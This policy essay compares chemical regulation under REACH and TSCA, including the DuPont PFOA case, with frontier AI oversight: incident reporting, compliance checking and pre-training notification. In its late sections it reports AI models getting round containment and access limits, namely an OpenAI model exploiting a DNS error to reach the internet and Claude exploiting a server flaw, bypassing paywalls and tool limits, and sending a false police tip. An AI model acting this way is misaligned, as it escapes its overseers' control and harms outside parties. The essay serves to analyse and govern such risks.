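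Free-riding matters less for AI test methods, since a developer whose method becomes the standard gains influence and a good reputation, and government institutes can develop methods at public expense. It matters more for reports of safeguard failures, because the company that reports one may be embarrassed while its competitors get most of the benefit. A law could therefore leave the sharing of test methods voluntary but require every frontier developer to report serious safeguard failures to a government institute, which would warn the other developers without naming the source.

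## Checking what companies submit

An authority that only counts shared dossiers will not notice the mistakes in them. Under REACH, ECHA checks every dossier for completeness and a sample for compliance, and the two checks give very different results for the same files.

### Completeness and compliance

ECHA runs a completeness check when a dossier arrives. Software tests whether the company has filled in the required fields, and ECHA confirms that the company has paid the fee. The regulation forbids ECHA from judging data quality at this stage. For years the software tested only whether the fields contained text, and companies could run it themselves before filing, so a dossier with nothing useful in it could normally pass.

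Since 2016, ECHA staff have also read some parts of the file. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) lists them: the identity of the substance, the reasons for omitting a study, proposals for tests on vertebrates, the chemical safety report, the reasons for opting out of a shared dossier, and the data on nanoscale forms. A file that gives "not available" as the chemical name now fails the check. But staff still don't assess the quality of the information, so a weak study passes if it is in the right place.

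ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025, read parts of 31 percent of them and refused 151, or about one in 93 of those received, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

In a compliance check, ECHA's scientists assess whether the data meet the legal requirements, for example whether a study followed a recognised method or whether a company has justified using results from a similar chemical. If the dossier falls short, ECHA drafts a decision, the company and national authorities comment, and the final decision sets a deadline for the missing data. For a long animal study, the deadline may be years away. The company can keep selling the chemical in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, ECHA notifies the national enforcement authority, which decides what to do.

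The regulation originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In September 2019 the member states unanimously backed an increase to 20 percent, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019). *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) justified the increase by citing ECHA's reports, the Commission's own review and a German study, which all indicated that many dossiers probably broke the rules. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach 20 percent for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest.

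ECHA has passed the overall figure. By the end of 2025, its checks had covered 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 percent of the total, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. That share overstates the effort, because a check on a shared dossier counts for every company that relies on it. The 190 full checks in 2025 covered more than 1,170 dossiers but only 179 substances. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 3,200 substances, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). That is about 15 percent of the number registered by the 2018 deadline.

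The pace has also slowed. ECHA made 313 checks in 2024 and 214 in 2025. But 24 of the 2025 checks covered only particular points, so ECHA narrowly missed its target of 200 full checks that year. It blamed changes in its teams and computer problems.

### What the German studies found

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) has done the most thorough outside check of REACH dossiers, on behalf of the German Environment Agency. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) could assess 1,814 of 1,932 dossiers on old substances made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They used decision trees based on the legal requirements to check eight topics, such as mutation, reproductive harm and build-up in living things. They rated each topic in each dossier as compliant, non-compliant or too complex to decide by this method.

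Only one of the 1,814 dossiers met the requirements on all eight topics. In 58 percent, at least one topic fell short, and in the remaining 42 percent, the researchers could not settle whether at least one topic met the requirements. Common faults included testing a material that did not match the registered substance and not following the proper guideline for a study.

One gap was enough to fail a dossier, so the 58 percent figure sounds worse than it is. If dossiers had an independent one in ten chance of a gap on each of eight topics, about 57 percent would have at least one (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). Most of the failing dossiers fell short on only one or two topics.

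The institute then looked more closely at the undecided cases. In most of them, a company had omitted a test or replaced it with other evidence. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, found that the non-compliant share ranged from 12 to 61 percent depending on the topic. BfR (2018) summarises the averages. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers for substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and examined 500 in more detail.

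| Study | Quantity a year | What the shares count | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 1,000 tonnes or more | Whole dossiers | One dossier | 58% | 42% |
| BfR, after closer checks | 1,000 tonnes or more | Average over topics | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| Oertel and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Average over topics | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Overall, between a quarter and a third of the required information was clearly inadequate, and about another third might have been. Oertel and colleagues warn that their method is not comparable with ECHA's official check. Non-compliance on a topic also doesn't mean the chemical is dangerous, and in some cases the company may only have documented a sound argument badly. But some faults went beyond paperwork. In a random sample, 28 percent of the key studies used a test material that the researchers did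 not consider the same as the registered substance.

ECHA's own checks found an even higher failure rate. By the end of 2013, it had judged 69 percent of the more than 1,000 dossiers it had checked to be non-compliant, according to BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. ECHA did not choose most of these dossiers at random, so the figure is weak evidence about dossiers in general. In 2025 it checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left a shared registration to file alone, and almost all failed.

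If an authority rejects one dossier in 93 on submission and finds serious gaps in a large share of those it reads closely, it has mainly been collecting companies' declarations. REACH did give officials files in which they could find these gaps, but only by reading them.

### The revision that Europe abandoned

The Commission knew about the problem and announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. According to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, the revision's aims included making dossiers more compliant, identifying hazardous substances better, simplifying authorisation and restriction, and tightening control of imports. Ideas the Commission discussed with member states in 2025 included letting registrations expire after ten years and letting ECHA revoke the registration of a company that failed to correct its dossier.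 Under REACH, a company's right to sell depends only weakly on the quality of its dossier, and either change would have strengthened that link.

The Commission postponed the proposal several times. On September 26, 2025, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the analysis behind draft laws, rejected the first version. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal. According to *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), a law firm's article in National Law Review, she said it would be wrong to reopen REACH at a time when companies needed legal certainty. The article interprets the decision as a response to pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties.

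The Council's paper argues for stopping because chemical companies in Europe face high energy costs and competition from firms that ignore EU rules, and a long legislative process would leave them unsure what to invest in. Cefic and the German chemical industry's association supported the decision, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Civil society groups opposed it and blamed lobbying. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society. Industry had more access, but these counts don't show whether that changed the outcome.

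The competitiveness argument supported both sides. In October 2025, the EU's heads of government called for a revision of REACH to make the chemical industry more competitive. But weak enforcement hurts the companies that pay for proper data. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

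The Commission can still change the technical annexes without a new law, and may ask for more data on low-tonnage substances. It has also promised better enforcement but given few details. It appears to have ruled out requiring registration of polymers or changing the registration procedure. Europe has spent more than five years trying to repair a weakness in a law it passed in 2006, so AI legislators have good reason to specify from the start what happens when a filing is bad.

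### Too few reviewers at the EPA

In the United States, by contrast, new chemicals have to wait for the EPA's finding, so they back up when the agency has too few staff. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its new chemical reviews within the 90 days the law allows. For the first ten existing chemicals it evaluated after the reform, the agency met the deadline for the first step but missed all but one of the later deadlines.

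The EPA completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals from 2017 to 2022, or about 194 a year, which is close to the number of full compliance checks ECHA made in 2025. Between 53 and 90 percent of the EPA's reviews took 181 days or more, according to a later GAO report cited in *GAO's Updated High-Risk List Still Includes EPA's Process* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025).

EPA officials blamed a lack of money and staff. GAO agreed that these shortages mattered but found that the agency had also planned poorly. Officials admitted that the agency's March 2021 assessment of its skills gaps was out of date and that they had no long-term plan for hiring and keeping staff. The chemicals office wrote a workforce plan in February 2024, then paused it after a reorganisation in October 2025 and new executive orders. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as only partly addressed.

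For GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), auditors interviewed 19 manufacturers that had submitted notices, and 16 reported delays. Some companies said the delays damaged relations with customers and gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The auditors picked the notices at random but warned that the sample was too small to generalise from, and they did not verify the companies' accounts. They also found that the programme did not follow most of 13 standard management practices. The programme's draft strategic plan of August 2024 had five goals but did not identify the resources needed to reach them.

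Funding for the EPA's work is also uncertain. The 2016 reform let the agency charge companies fees toward the cost of that work, but only for ten years. On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended this power to December 11, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Early in the year, House and Senate committees had held hearings on drafts that would have renewed the fees and amended TSCA. The Senate draft focused on reviews of new chemicals. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators in August not to weaken the act.

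Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached, and Democrats then won both chambers. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought in mid-November that the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees because they bring in revenue, but that larger changes were unlikely. A regulator whose fees can lapse every few months will struggle to hire toxicologists for permanent jobs, and tying the renewal to a disputed reform makes the funding depend on settling the dispute.

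### The duty to report harm

Compliance checks and reviews cover what companies file, but TSCA also requires companies to report some of what they learn later. Under section 8(e), a company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk. The agency generally interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. The duty covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and it applies even if the EPA has not asked for the information. On paper, this would give the agency the evidence of danger it used to need before it could order tests.

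In practice, the company decides whether its information meets the standard. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files and handed over anything they should have reported. It received more than 10,000 studies and reports.

DuPont's handling of PFOA is the best-known violation. DuPont used PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that the chemical had passed from a mother to her baby. A few years later it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities. DuPont did not send these findings to the EPA, which learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont on behalf of a local farmer.

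The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. DuPont argued that it had no legal duty to report, and in December 2005 it settled without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and promised to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA described the penalty as the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case under a federal environmental law. DuPont's sales that year were about $27 billion, so the penalty equalled three to four hours of sales.

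Private lawsuits cost DuPont far more. A separate settlement with residents paid for a panel of epidemiologists, who by 2012 had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. That was about 65 times the EPA's penalty, but it came 36 years after the blood tests. The reporting rule might have prevented much of that delay if violations had carried a large fine or if the EPA had had a way to detect them.

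### Incident reports for AI

AI laws also require companies to report harm, but define it differently. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to have already happened: a breach of the model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

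Under a definition that requires proof of injury, DuPont would have had nothing to report in 1981, because nobody could yet show that PFOA had injured anyone. The AI equivalent of DuPont's blood test is an internal result showing that a model already on sale gives far more help with a biological weapon than the developer had thought. Because no incident has occurred, California's 15-day reporting deadline does not start, though the developer might include the result in the risk summary for its next model.

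The EU rules come closer to section 8(e). The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines also apply only after an incident, although a theft of weights counts even if nobody is hurt. But the Code separately requires developers to update their risk report and send the new version to the AI Office if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting a risk no longer holds. This covers a dangerous test result, but it binds only signatories, and the developer decides for itself when its case has failed, as DuPont did.

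A duty modelled on section 8(e) would improve the American laws, and the DuPont case suggests two changes to the model. The law should give examples of reportable findings, such as a released model crossing the developer's own danger threshold, so that a company cannot easily claim the standard was unclear. The maximum penalty should also rise with the company's revenue. A developer earning $20 billion a year takes in California's maximum of $1 million per violation in about 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million.

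Even then, outsiders would rarely learn of a hidden finding on their own. The EPA found out about PFOA through a lawsuit over dead cattle. An employee who has seen a test result is a more dependable source than a lawsuit that happens to uncover the right documents. SB 53 protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

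### Who checks the AI filings

The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through the developer's interface or with access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can be fined for breaching their main duties, giving false or incomplete answers, or refusing access. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to risks.

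The AI Office's power to test models is stronger than any checking power ECHA has. To confirm a rat study, ECHA can order an audit of the laboratory, as it did 12 times in 2025, but repeating the study would take months or years and kill more animals. The AI Office can repeat many evaluations in days. An AI regulator therefore doesn't have to rely as much on company documents, although developers can more easily hide things that outsiders cannot test, such as how they trained a model or use it internally.

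The AI Office's weakness is that the AI Act does not say how much it must check, whereas REACH requires checks on at least 20 percent of registration dossiers. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 people, but they also handle policy, research and support for European AI companies, so only some of them examine frontier models. American states have even less capacity. California's attorney general can sue a developer that makes a false statement or breaks its own framework, but no agency has a duty to read the published reports and test the claims in them.

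One of the best current examples of checking a frontier report comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

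After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In chemical registration terms, the dossier was complete and its conclusion was probably true, but the data supported it less well than they appeared to.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and a separate review found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models more than what it had observed in current ones.

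Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access that the law did not require. But a company that opens its files voluntarily also decides what the public learns from them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the evidence could help other developers speed up, which may well be a good reason. METR cannot fine developers or compel less willing ones to cooperate. The AI Office can do both, and could read the redacted evidence under a duty of confidentiality.

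### How much checking is enough?

The share of dossiers an authority should check depends on the penalty for failing a check. Suppose a proper study costs C, and a company considers submitting a poor substitute. The authority checks a share p of dossiers, and a company caught with a poor substitute must pay for the proper study plus a fine F. The poor substitute then costs p(C + F) on average, so the proper study is cheaper only if F is more than C(1 − p)/p.

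With C at about €105,000, the average cost to companies of an ECHA demand for missing data, the fines would have to be:

| Share checked | Fine needed, as a multiple of C | Fine needed for a €105,000 study |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | More than 19 | About €2 million |
| 20 percent | More than 4 | €420,000 |
| 50 percent | More than 1 | €105,000 |
| 100 percent | Any fine at all | Any fine at all |

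Raising the share of dossiers checked from 5 to 20 percent therefore cut the fine needed to deter bad filings by nearly four-fifths. But a company that fails a REACH check usually just has to supply the missing data, so the fine is close to zero and waiting to be caught is cheaper unless every dossier is checked. Even then, the company gains by paying later. Companies have other reasons to file good data, such as lawsuits and reputation, and some of the bad dossiers were honest mistakes. The calculation still suggests that REACH needed penalties at least as much as more checks.

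A check can also miss the problem. If an authority reads every file but notices only half of the faults, a company is as likely to be caught as if the authority read half the files and noticed every fault in them. Reading every published AI risk report would not be a full check, since METR needed internal evidence to see the weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. Faults are even less likely to be caught when a model can recognise an evaluation as a test.

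Honest reporting also costs AI developers much more than it costs chemical companies. A developer that reports a dangerous result may have to delay a release, and a month's delay could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue hundreds of millions of dollars. If regulators catch half of the developers that conceal such results, the fine has to exceed the cost of the delay to deter them. The EU's maximum fine is in that range, but California's is lower.

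Full checking of the most capable models is feasible. If ten developers each filed four reports a year, an authority would have 40 to examine, about a fifth of what ECHA or the EPA gets through. If each report took five specialists a month, the work would take 200 person-months a year, or about 17 full-time people. Even a team that small could be hard to hire, because AI companies pay very high salaries for the same skills. The EPA's record shows the risk of a legislature setting deadlines without making sure that the agency can hire.

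Smaller models are more numerous, so the authority would need to check a sample of them, choosing some at random and some for risk. ECHA's early failure rate of 69 percent is a poor estimate of the rate across all dossiers because ECHA mostly picked suspicious ones. A random sample of 100 files would give the overall failure rate to within about ten percentage points.

Several small authorities may check less than one large one. Britain set up its own version of REACH when it left the EU's system. Its regulator completed 13 compliance checks in 2025, six of which led to draft decisions, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*. California, New York and Illinois are in a similar position, and the same few developers file in all three. One state could examine a report in depth and share its findings with the others, if their laws let them exchange the confidential parts.

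## When in a product's life the check happens

An authority can only check what a company files, and under both chemical laws a company files when it is close to selling. A TSCA notice is due 90 days before commercial production, and a REACH dossier is due before a company makes or imports a tonne a year. Both laws only lightly regulate the research that comes before, which may take years.

### The research exemptions

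Under TSCA, a company can make a new chemical for research without notifying the EPA, as long as it makes no more than the work reasonably requires. The act sets no limit in kilograms. A technically qualified person must supervise the research, and the company must warn those who handle the chemical of any risk it has reason to know about. To test-market the chemical with a limited group of customers, the company has to apply for an exemption, which the EPA must grant or refuse within 45 days.

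REACH exempts scientific research under controlled conditions from registration, authorisation and restriction if it uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. A second exemption, with no fixed limit on quantity, covers companies that are scaling up production or trying a substance with customers. The company must notify ECHA of the substance, the quantity and the customers taking part, and can normally start two weeks later. ECHA can require that only staff of the named customers handle the substance, that it never reach the public, and that the company collect the leftovers for disposal. The exemption lasts five years, and ECHA can extend it.

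This light treatment makes sense for three reasons. Nobody can test a substance without first making some, so a law that demanded data before any production would be impossible to obey. Most candidate chemicals never leave the laboratory, and a full dossier on each would waste money and test animals. Above all, the harm a chemical does usually depends on how much of it reaches people, and a flask of solvent in a fume hood exposes only a few trained workers.

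The law is much stricter when a small amount of a chemical can do great harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a country hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for research and other permitted purposes. A laboratory that wants to make more than 100 grams a year for research needs its government's approval, even if it never intends to sell any.

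### Checks after sales begin

A check before sale relies on forecasts, and GAO found that the volumes and uses in a TSCA notice can change substantially once production begins. For example, if the EPA clears a solvent for ten tonnes a year in sealed equipment, the company could later sell a thousand tonnes in spray cans without amending its notice, unless the agency has issued an order or a significant new use rule.

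Every four years, companies must report to the EPA how much of a chemical they make or import and what it is for, usually if a site handles at least 25,000 pounds a year. These reports don't reopen the EPA's original review of the chemical. EPA officials told GAO that they could review many more chemicals if companies had to run tests once production became substantial. In 2005, GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the agency the power to require this. The 2016 reform made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but it did not require them automatically when production reached a set volume.

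Under REACH, a company must update its dossier when its tonnage band, its uses or its knowledge of the hazards changes. This duty is better than the American one, but companies often ignored it, and by the Commission's 2018 review they had never updated most of their dossiers. Since 2020 a separate regulation has set deadlines for updates, mostly between three and twelve months.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to monitor them after release. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty, and do not have to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. The paper, which received support or input from organisations including Amazon and Microsoft, argues that one company can reasonably carry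 the main responsibility before sale, but that everyone in the chain should share information afterwards, when unforeseen harms appear. Chemical law supports this, because the maker of a solvent often learns about a new use only from its customers.

### What a phase-out can undo

A late check is less of a problem if officials can reverse the harm, which is much easier with some chemicals than others. Methylene chloride evaporates and mostly breaks down in the air within months, so exposure falls soon after sales stop. Exposure to PFOS, a close relative of the PFOA in the DuPont case, lasts much longer. 3M used it in fabric protectors and firefighting foam, and scientists found it in the blood of people all over the world.

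In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, and it had largely done so by the end of 2002. By 2018, the average level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 85 percent. But PFOS does not break down in nature. Nearly everyone tested still had some in their blood, and it remained in soil and groundwater, especially around airfields where crews had trained with firefighting foam. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFOS and related chemicals. The EPA set its first binding limit for PFOS in drinking water in 2024, more than two decades after the phase-out began.

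### Models used only inside the company

The EU AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market," which means first supplying a model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The act does not cover research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Unlike the exemptions in chemical law, this exemption has no quantity limit, required supervisor or end date. The main duty that can arise earlier is to notify the Commission once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk.

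According to the act's preamble, a company's own model is exempt from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that answers customers through the company's app therefore counts as on the market. A model that engineers use to write code and plan experiments probably doesn't, although a lawyer could argue that it is essential to the products they build with it.

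Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. But if a developer keeps its best model for its own staff and sells a smaller one, the EU's rules may never apply to the best one.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before releasing a model or deciding to use one "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively." The state's emergency office receives quarterly summaries of the internal risk assessments but has no duty to verify them.

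The AI Office can test models and seek fines, but it may have no authority over a model that nobody sells. California's law covers that model but does not assign anyone to examine it. Other efforts also focus on release. In the nine frontier AI frameworks that CSIS compared, risk assessment means judging the risks a model might pose when deployed. Under agreements with five American developers, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests their models before public release.

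### Two cases from the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) adds that the error was in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

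The public learned about the pause late and in pieces. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, dated the decision to September 25, five days after the start date OpenAI later gave. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI had already halted development once that summer, after an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It promised to end the September pause only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It announced on October 23 that it had resumed training, three weeks after doing so, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet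 access* reported.

OpenAI made substantial changes. Under the rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, which safeguards were enough and when to restart.

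Anthropic's case came from evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude doing four kinds of things that it should not have done:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
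- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

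In one case, which Fortune reported in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police marked it as spam but complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Another check before release would not have prevented this, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 and the problem was that the test could reach a real website.

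Both accounts come mainly from the companies, and Anthropic did not name most of the organisations involved. The cases are good evidence that developers' internal work already affects outsiders and that two of the best-funded laboratories did not keep their experiments contained, but the known harm was small, so they are weak evidence that a model in development could cause a catastrophe.

### The argument for an earlier check

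The chemical research exemptions assume that a small quantity does limited harm. This assumption does not fit a model, because it has most of its abilities before the developer sells any copies, and the developer can run thousands of copies internally. Containment is also harder because a capable model, unlike a solvent, can search for a way out.

An early check could also reduce the risk of theft. Once training has produced a model's weights, a thief who copies them can keep them permanently, whatever the developer planned for the model. Internal use matters for another reason if models help build their successors, as METR's November assessment suggests they do at Anthropic. A developer's strongest model might then have its largest effects before any outsider has seen it.

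By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent the training budget and may have promised customers a product, so changing the plan is much harder than it was before the training run. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safe*, the proposal for approving frontier models, would require developers to get permission before training.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, placed a model, Astra, at that level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

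OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

These are company rules, however, and the company can change them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with AI laws. Its separate Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. In August OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

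REACH's exemption for notified research would be a good model for a legal duty to notify an authority before starting a training run above a high threshold. The developer would have to state who would have access and how it would protect the weights, monitor the model and stop the run if necessary. It could start two weeks later unless the authority objected or added conditions, such as no internet access. This would be much less of a burden than requiring approval, and it would not affect university research.

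### Cost, secrecy and models that do not exist yet

The notice would cost little, but the conditions could cost more. eWeek put OpenAI's monitoring at about 20 percent extra computation during development. That is a large expense for a frontier company, but small compared with the possible harm if a model at the Critical threshold escapes. Delay is a more serious problem. A backlog like the EPA's for new chemicals would stop frontier research, so the run should start by default if the authority misses its deadline. TSCA's original 90-day rule worked badly because chemicals went on sale once the deadline passed, but here the authority could still act before release.

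Developers also have good reason to keep training plans secret, since a rival could copy the methods. An inspector could protect that secrecy by reading the plans on the company's premises and taking away only a conclusion. OpenAI has begun something similar with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure environment on site, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This shows that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer, but OpenAI invited them and can end the arrangement, which it could not do with an official inspector.

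The objection that nobody can judge a model before it exists is harder to answer. A developer can look for clues in smaller models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. A developer can also test a model partway through training, which chemists cannot do with a molecule. Both methods can miss abilities that appear only later or at a larger scale.

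Limited internal use of a finished model can reveal problems before the public encounters them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. A rule that banned internal use until a model had passed every test would remove this useful source of evidence.

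An early check can avoid most of the difficulty by examining the laboratory. Officials can find out whether its test environment is connected to the internet, or whether one employee could copy the weights, without predicting what a model will be able to do. Similarly, governments approve facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But inspectors can overlook a configuration error as easily as the company can. More outside testing can also create new security weaknesses. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story that Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted.

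### Withdrawing a model

If a developer runs a model on its own servers, a check after release can still be effective because the developer can add filters, ban users, restrict tools or shut the model down. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed how quickly a government can force a shutdown. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already helped cause, such as data theft, or stop attack programs written with its help from working.

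A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these options. Copies of the weights do not decay, whereas the PFOS in a person's blood falls by half in roughly five years if exposure stops. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Such a requirement could work for a hosted model, but once the weights are released, nobody could shut down the copies outside the developer's control.

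A developer can keep fixing a model's flaws for longer if it hosts the model before releasing the weights. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws, tests before release find eight of them, and three months of hosted use reveal one more. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, two flaws circulate permanently. If it waits three months, only one does. If it never publishes the weights, it can still fix that last flaw when somebody finds it.

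The numbers are invented. Hosted use would not reveal everything, because outsiders with the weights can remove safeguards or retrain the model in ways a hosted service does not allow. The developer would have to test those changes itself during the three months. Waiting also delays the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies, so a mandatory waiting period makes sense only for models near the frontier, where a mistake could do the most damage. REACH's research exemption already works this way, limiting access to a known list of customers until the trial is over. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 was an early step of this kind, although for a hosted model.
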